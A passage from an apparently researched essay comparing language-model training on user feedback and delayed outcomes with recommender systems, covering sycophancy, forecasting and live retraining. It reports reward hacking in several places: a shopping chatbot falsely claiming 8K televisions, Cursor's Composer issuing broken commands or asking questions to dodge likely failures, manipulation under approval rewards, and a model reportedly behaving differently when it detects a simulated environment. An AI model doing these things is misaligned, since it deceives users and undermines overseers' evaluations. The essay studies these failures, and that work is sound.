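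The researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble, and no real people took part, so the results don't show how often this happens in products. They also tried rewarding approval over up to ten turns rather than one or two. The models did not become noticeably more harmful, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

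User feedback can also shift a whole model toward its audience. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of initially identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democrats and the other from an audience that was 90% Republicans. On new survey questions that divide the parties, the two models then gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. In a smaller experiment, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the general population reduced the disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. The 90% split was a deliberate stress test, and real audiences are more mixed. Unlike a recommender, which adapts to different audiences by showing them different existing articles, this training changes the model that generates the text.

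### Why another Meta team avoided thumbs

Meta also has a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe its first 15 versions in *CharacterFlywheel* and state that their goal was to increase engagement. They measured engagement by breadth, roughly how regularly people chat, and depth, the amount of activity among those who chat at all. Seven of the eight versions they released after the public launch in July 2024 beat the baseline in seven-day A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

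The team trained classifiers to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-up, hearts and whether someone would write again within ten minutes. It decided not to use the classifiers as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for reasons that also help explain the other episodes. Users gave many thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries and flattery are common. Their reactions often reflected the conversation so far rather than the latest reply. The mix of positive and negative reactions also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could score well by recognizing the topic.

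Another of the team's reasons was that feedback could arrive minutes late. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users often gave no reaction and saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the question got no credit even if it had made the answer possible. A model trained on thumbs would therefore learn to give a long answer straight away instead of asking what the user meant.

Instead, the main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and marked the more engaging one. The classifiers for thumbs-up and continued conversation only helped select good replies for the model to imitate, which pushes the model toward those user reactions less strongly than using them as the reward would.

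This did not prevent every failure. By the reward model's estimate, version 12 beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with typically 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic, the figure was 43.7%. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had trained too hard against an imperfect reward model, and afterward it treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

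Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in live chats 61% of the time for chats from the same period, but only 50% to 51% of the time, roughly chance, for batches collected over the next three months.

Meta found the problem with version 12 within a week because the outcome it cared about was engagement over one week. The published tests cannshow whether people still enjoyed their characters six months later. In one of Meta's feed experiments, an early gain in activity later became a loss.

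### Can experts judge an answer at once?

There is good reason to expect language models to avoid the worst problems of recommender systems, because an expert can check an answer's facts, code or tone before anyone relies on it. YouTube's evaluators can similarly assess a single video, but nobody can look through a stranger's feed and tell whether hundreds of choices were right for that person. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses.

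The April 2025 episode supports this argument, since OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that did not show up in the user data. But their judgment helped only after the company decided to take it into account. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over a model's behavior even if the A/B tests look good.

Han and colleagues take the opposite view of experts, arguing that paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, which may not match what ordinary people want from a chatbot. This objection is reasonable for matters of taste. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models matched a single annotator's choice of the more engaging reply only about 60% of the time, but 71% to 73% of the time on pairs where three annotators had all agreed. Much of the difficulty came from disagreement among annotators. Guidelines look safer, though, for deciding whether ChatGPT should have praised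 the cereal cafe.

An expert who reads one exchange also can't see the effects of a month of them. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they found that it was better at recognizing mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The expert can't know how a piece of advice will turn out either, so some researchers now collect ratings in hindsight.

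### Return visits as a goal

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company still looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. This inference resembles Zuckerberg's assumption that people do more of what is valuable to them.

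In the same post, OpenAI reports that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it doesn't define those measures or give any results. This is OpenAI's main update on the promise it made in April.

Accounts from inside the company suggest that return visits remained a pressing goal. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal is compatible with the August policy, but growth in daily users over less than three months doesn't measure long-term satisfaction.

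In December Altman sent employees a "code red" memo asking for improvements to ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Magzter adds that he wanted "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. According to the report, training on such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had significantly raised daily use on OpenAI's internal dashboards. Altman reportedly believed that the company had dealt with the worst of the side effects and could now benefit from using these signals.

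User preferences had apparently shaped GPT-4o well beyond the April update. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a post by the blogger ziyunli, quotes passages from the Journal's report about a method that employees called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals did little better on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. If that is right, OpenAI could see before release that the model's popularity was growing faster than its abilities.

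The commercial pressure has continued. ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

There is little outside evidence on whether frequent use is good for people. OpenAI and MIT followed 981 daily ChatGPT users for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already lonely may have used it more, but either way, heavy use was a poor indicator of well-being.

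OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day by then, and some of them protested that its successor was cold. These users had kept using GPT-4o for months after OpenAI offered them a newer model, so it would score well with them on any measure of retention, whether or not it did them good.

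## Language models trained on outcomes that arrive late

People now give language models many tasks whose answers nobody can judge until later. Career advice may take years to prove right or wrong. An election forecast resolves on election day. A research plan succeeds or fails once somebody runs the experiments. Code that passes every test today may cause trouble next year, when another programmer has to change it.

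Delayed-outcome training means training a model on results that become known only well after it has acted. Some developers use real outcomes, either waiting for them or using past questions whose answers are now known. Some simulate what happens next and ask for a rating afterward. Others train a second model to predict the outcome and use its prediction as the reward.

Developers may mostly avoid the problem when they train models for long research tasks. OpenAI's Deep Research is a tool that writes long reports from web sources. Interconnects' 2025 newsletter post *What comes next with reinforcement learning* infers from OpenAI's brief description that training improved the separate steps of such a task, and that OpenAI did not reward the model for the end result.

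### Forecasting questions that have already resolved

Researchers have made the most progress with forecasting, because they rarely have to wait for outcomes. A model's training data end at some date, so it has no record of later events, even those its developers know about. A developer can take a question whose answer is already known, show the model only news from before a cutoff date, and score its forecast at once.

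Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. The penalty for each forecast was its Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance of the event is q, the average penalty is

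q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. The model therefore does best by reporting the true chance. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

On 1,265 later questions, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.215 and OpenAI's o1, a far larger model, scored 0.202. The trained model scored 0.190 when the researchers combined seven of its forecasts for each question. Polymarket's prices were still much more accurate, at 0.151. During training, the researchers showed the model each question only once, in date order, because it started to memorize the answers on a second pass.

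Later projects got similar gains from larger models. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on events that resolved within days or weeks. The model's Brier score on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, fell by half. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, reports that training on about 10,000 resolved questions brought an open model slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, after which further training stopped helping. Lightning Rod Labs, where several of these researchers work, has also applied the method to hospital records, where the outcome appears later in the same patient's file.

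*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got more training out of each outcome by having a model forecast the same event on several dates, searching the news available at each one, and scoring every forecast against the eventual result. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks and worked better than using one date per event. But the 3,965 tasks still contain only 1,028 separate results, so forecasts about the same event tend to be right or wrong together.

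### Failures that had nothing to do with waiting

Several of these projects had problems that faster feedback would not have prevented. One involved GRPO, a standard training algorithm that has the model answer a question several times, then reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The usual version also divides the scores by their spread within the group.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model answers 10% once and 1% once. If the event doesn't happen, the 1% forecast has the lower penalty, by 0.0099. If it does happen, the 1% forecast has the higher penalty, by 0.1701. On average 10% is the better answer, since 0.1 × 0.1701 is larger than 0.9 × 0.0099. But dividing each difference by the spread of the two penalties makes both differences the same size. Training then pushes the model toward the 1% forecast, because it has the lower penalty nine times out of ten.

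Turtel, Franklin and colleagues saw this distortion in practice. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without it, 7.9% were, but the model began to mix Chinese with English and produce gibberish. Ye and colleagues prove that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. The distortion doesn't require a long delay, and would also occur if the model were predicting a coin toss one second ahead.

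Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, considered waiting for events too slow, so they used language models to write questions from old news articles. More than 40% of the questions they first selected contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the text. Removing the leaked answers fixed this. Such leaks are a drawback of using old articles, and waiting for real events would have avoided them.

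They also had to change the reward. The model gave a short answer and its confidence in it. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model became badly overconfident. When they used only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under this score, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns on average only 0.0025 more than "Unknown", so training did little to encourage guessing. Adding a bonus for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" to about 4%.

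A market price gives a model another way to score well without doing much research. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to search for evidence 7 to 90 days before each event resolved. When they let models see Polymarket's price, every model's forecasts moved toward it, so they hid the price during training and in the main test. Their trained model then scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and three other models. Always answering 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The test was hard because it excluded questions on which the market was nearly certain, but the market still scored 0.189.

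### Waiting one day

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict real events, waiting only until the next day for the outcomes. Every evening their system asked a model 500 questions, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The following evening it looked up the answers and updated the model. After eight days, three small open models had become more accurate and better calibrated.

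The system dropped an average of 36% of the questions because they had no answer when it checked. Some were about events that had been postponed, and others were about events that were reported late, so the model learned mainly from events that resolve on schedule. A longer wait would also slow the experiment. Eight rounds of 90-day questions would have taken about two years if each round had started only after the previous round's answers came in.

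### Asking for a rating after the result

A shopper may like a chatbot's advice about which television to buy until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one set of models on ratings given right after such a conversation and another on ratings given after the shopper had made a choice and learned how it turned out. A larger language model played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes of their choices, a method called hindsight simulation.

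They measured the true value of each conversation separately. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without a required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true value fell below zero. It learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The researchers then tested both kinds of training with 200 people.

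| Result for human shoppers | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the models.

The method works because an immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating, but exaggerating doesn't change the resolution of a simulated television. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot doesn't get a higher rating by misleading the person who rates it. But it can still get a higher rating by recommending whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator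 wrongly assumed that extended warranties always pay off, training would favor a chatbot that sells them.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about delay than it appears. The chatbot had a table of every product's features that the shopper couldn't see, and a reviewer with that table could have caught the false claims immediately. Advice about changing careers can't be checked this way, because nobody has an equivalent table.

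### Predicted outcomes as rewards

A company can avoid both waiting and simulation by training a model to predict the outcome and using the prediction as the reward. A surrogate index similarly estimates later results from early behavior. Meta trained a language model to write advertisements this way, with predicted clicks as the reward. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model's ads got more clicks in a large live test.

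*AIGP* (2026) describes a language-model system that sets discounts for an online store. A second model estimates the long-term value of each discount, and the system uses these estimates to choose discounts and train its pricing model. Across 50,000 past cases, sorted into ten groups by estimated value, the estimates correlated strongly with sales over the next 7 and 14 days. In a live test, sales rose by 8.3% over seven days.

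Two weeks is a short time for measuring long-term value. A discount may bring forward purchases customers would have made a month later, or lead them to wait for the next sale. A strong correlation across products also doesn't establish that the model can pick the best discount for each one, because popular products probably get high estimates and sell well at almost any discount.

### Models that learn from live use

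Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that feedback usually arrives within an hour. In a live test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

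Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It must issue a correctly formatted instruction to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid instructions, so Composer learned to issue broken ones on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor later noticed that Composer was making fewer edits because it had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes.

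Both tricks make sense if, say, a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1, and making no edit earns 0. If a task has a 30% chance of success, attempting it earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so a broken command or a question scores better. Cursor started counting broken commands as failures and changed the reward for edits. Meta's character team had worried about the opposite problem, that training on thumbs feedback would discourage useful questions.

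Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. That is plausible for a broken command, but it helps less with code that works today and will be hard to change next year, because a user who keeps the edit looks satisfied.

SalesLoop learns from outcomes that take longer to arrive. It ranks potential customers for a car company's sales staff, and each month it is trained on which of them placed an order within 30 days. It produces rankings rather than text, but its training method is adapted from GRPO. In a 160-day test in two Chinese provinces, it raised orders by 4.7% and 8.7% compared with the control groups, and its advantage grew over time.

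Even this system rewards early sales more than late ones. Zhang multiplies the reward for each sale by 1 − τ/30, where τ is the number of days until the customer ordered. A sale on day 15 therefore gets half the reward of an immediate one, and a sale on day 30 gets none. The reward is also larger for customers the model had ranked higher, and a sale to the customer ranked first gets about ten times the reward of a sale to the customer ranked thousandth. The model thus learns mostly from customers it had already ranked highly, who also got more attention from the sales staff.

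### A simulated business with a 90-day wait

The tasks so far mostly involve one answer and one result. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model's decisions keep affecting its later choices. The model buys produce for a wholesaler for 90 days. If it delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in the following weeks. The model can fill the gap with emergency purchases, but they cost about two and a half times the usual price.

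When the researchers trained an open model on daily scores for restocking single items, those scores rose but the 90-day results fell. The simulation can restart from any morning of an earlier run, so they then had the model practice by taking over partway through quarters that stronger models had played.

In a business it had not seen before, the trained model stuck to its commitments more often. It withdrew a customer's protection against short deliveries 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

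### Five predictions from the recommender record

If language models follow the path of recommender systems, several things should happen. Each prediction in the table could turn out to be false.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Developers will substitute faster signals for late outcomes | Companies routinely train their products on outcomes that take months, with no earlier stand-in |
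| Exploitation will grow with the amount of optimization done before outcomes arrive | The gap between proxy and outcome stays the same however much training happens between checks |
| Short launch tests will sometimes have the wrong sign | Long holdbacks for many model releases all agree with the short tests |
| Training will find a new way to exploit each repaired proxy | Models train much longer on a repaired reward, and audits find no new exploit |
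| Predicted outcomes will fail where the new policy departs from past data | Predictions remain accurate for the new model's own outputs |

Replacing late outcomes with proxies is already common. Cursor uses reactions that arrive within an hour, Meta uses predicted clicks, and the pricing system uses an estimate that its developers checked after two weeks. Han, Zhang and colleagues mention another live forecasting system, from UniPat AI, that rewards the model's process according to a rubric instead of waiting for the result. Their own system uses real outcomes, but only for questions that resolve the next day. SalesLoop is the best counterexample, because it waits 30 days despite its bonus for speed. Forecasters who train on archives also use real outcomes, so the prediction holds better for live products than for language models in general.

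There is good evidence that more optimization leads to more exploitation. When Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside tests eventually fell. With live retraining, a lot of this optimization could happen while a company waits for an outcome. A company that released a new version every five hours would make 288 updates before it saw its first 60-day outcome.

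It is less clear how much the time between checks matters. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that gets new grades from a stronger model every few hundred training steps. Within a reasonable range, the interval did not affect the results much. This suggests that occasional corrections can be very effective, though the stronger model could supply grades on request, unlike a real outcome that is months away.

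The prediction about launch tests has the least support. In the simulated business, daily scores and 90-day results moved in opposite directions, and hindsight simulation found a similar split between satisfaction and true value. Both results come from simulations and compare different measures, whereas the recommender reversals mostly involved the same measure at two times. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made the model more flattering, did well in its live test, but a longer test wasn't needed to reveal the problem. In the SalesLoop test, the early gain grew. Platform experts at the workshop also thought that short-term and long-term effects usually agree, so reversals may be just as uncommon for language models.

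New exploits tend to follow repairs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to critique answers by matching human critiques. The researchers first rewarded it for the share of human points it covered, and it produced far too many critiques. A list of 40 objections will probably include all four of a person's points, and this reward did not penalize the other 36. They switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points, and after longer training the model began to repeat the same critique. The forecasting model that became overconfident with one version of GRPO and wrote gibberish with another is a similar case.

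But "each" may be too strong. Baldo and colleagues used a language model to search for new exploits during training and write penalties for them. This allowed longer training with better results on outside tests, and the benefit remained after they retrained the reward model on the exploits they had found. One can always claim that the next exploit is still undiscovered, so for a fair test, researchers have to decide in advance how long to train and how hard to search for exploits.

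Predicted outcomes can fail under a new policy for the same reason that old surrogates do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a reward model's good fit to old answers guarantees little about new ones. For example, the reward model for Meta's version 12 chatbot rated it highly, but users didn't. Zhang likewise reports that sales models that were more accurate on old data often did worse in use. The successful discount test counts against the prediction, but only for the first seven days, and it may not have moved prices far from those in the old data.

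### Where the comparison breaks down

Archived outcomes are most useful when the model's answer doesn't affect what happens. A small research model's prediction doesn't change who wins an election, so one old question can train any number of new models. Archives are less useful for training a model to give advice, because advice can change the outcome. An archive may record what happened to people who took a job, but not what would have happened if a chatbot had talked them out of it. Recommenders have the same problem, because their archives contain only responses to what they chose to show. The simulated business avoids it because, unlike a real business, it can restart from the same morning and try another decision.

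Experts can also check a language model's answers before release, which is harder to do with a personal feed, but fast retraining reduces this advantage. Cursor runs automated tests on each version, but five hours leaves people little time to read its output. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently. Tests in simulated environments may therefore miss how the model behaves for customers.

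Unlike a click predictor, a language model can reason about consequences. It can work out that a restaurant will order less after a short delivery, and could in principle avoid delivering short without experiencing the loss. So far models do this unreliably. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 simulated quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. The model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the drop in orders in 21.4% of these quarters, but it both wrote this and protected all its customers within the next three days in only 3.7% of the 323. Only three of the 16 leading models they tested earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule.

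Reasoning about consequences can also help a model exploit a reward. Composer's broken commands were useful only on tasks it was likely to fail, so it had to recognize those tasks to benefit.

Another difference is that recommenders adapt to each person, while most language models learn from all users together, as *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) points out. A bad lesson from one group's feedback can therefore affect everyone. The paper also warns that a model may shape users' beliefs and later learn from them, as a recommender may shape tastes. In real chat records, users' messages became less varied after some new GPT versions came out. That fits the warning, but people may also have started using the new versions for different tasks.

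### Does delay alone predict failure?

Rastogi and colleagues consider the gap between fast decisions and slow feedback a key obstacle for chatbots as well as recommenders. Forecasting is a good test of how much of the trouble comes from that gap, because people can agree on who won an election even if they disagree about whether the result was good. Forecasting models improved on questions they had never seen, which suggests that late outcomes alone are not enough to make models worse or teach them to look good while their predictions deteriorate. The models' failures came from leaked answers, badly scaled rewards and a score that made "Unknown" nearly as good as a guess.

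Most of these models were trained without any wait for outcomes, so their results don't prove that waiting is harmless. The archive supplied the result as soon as the model answered, so researchers could find a mistake and start again the same week. If every correction had taken 90 days, they might have used a proxy instead. Polymarket's price, which predicts events well and updates constantly, would have been a better proxy than most recommenders have, and a career adviser has nothing comparable.

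The systems that did wait also improved. FutureWorld waited a day and SalesLoop a month, and both learned from a result that was easy to define. Composer got feedback within an hour and exploited it. Delay alone is therefore a poor predictor of failure, at least up to a month. In these cases, it mattered more whether the reward measured the result the designer wanted.

Researchers could measure the effect of delay by training two copies of a forecasting model on the same 90-day questions, with the same computing budget and deadline. One copy would get each answer from the archive at once. The other would get it after 90 simulated days and learn from a market price in the meantime. If the second copy learned to predict the price well but the events badly, delay would have caused the failure by making a proxy necessary. The experiment would need no real waiting, and everyone would agree on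 which forecasts were right.
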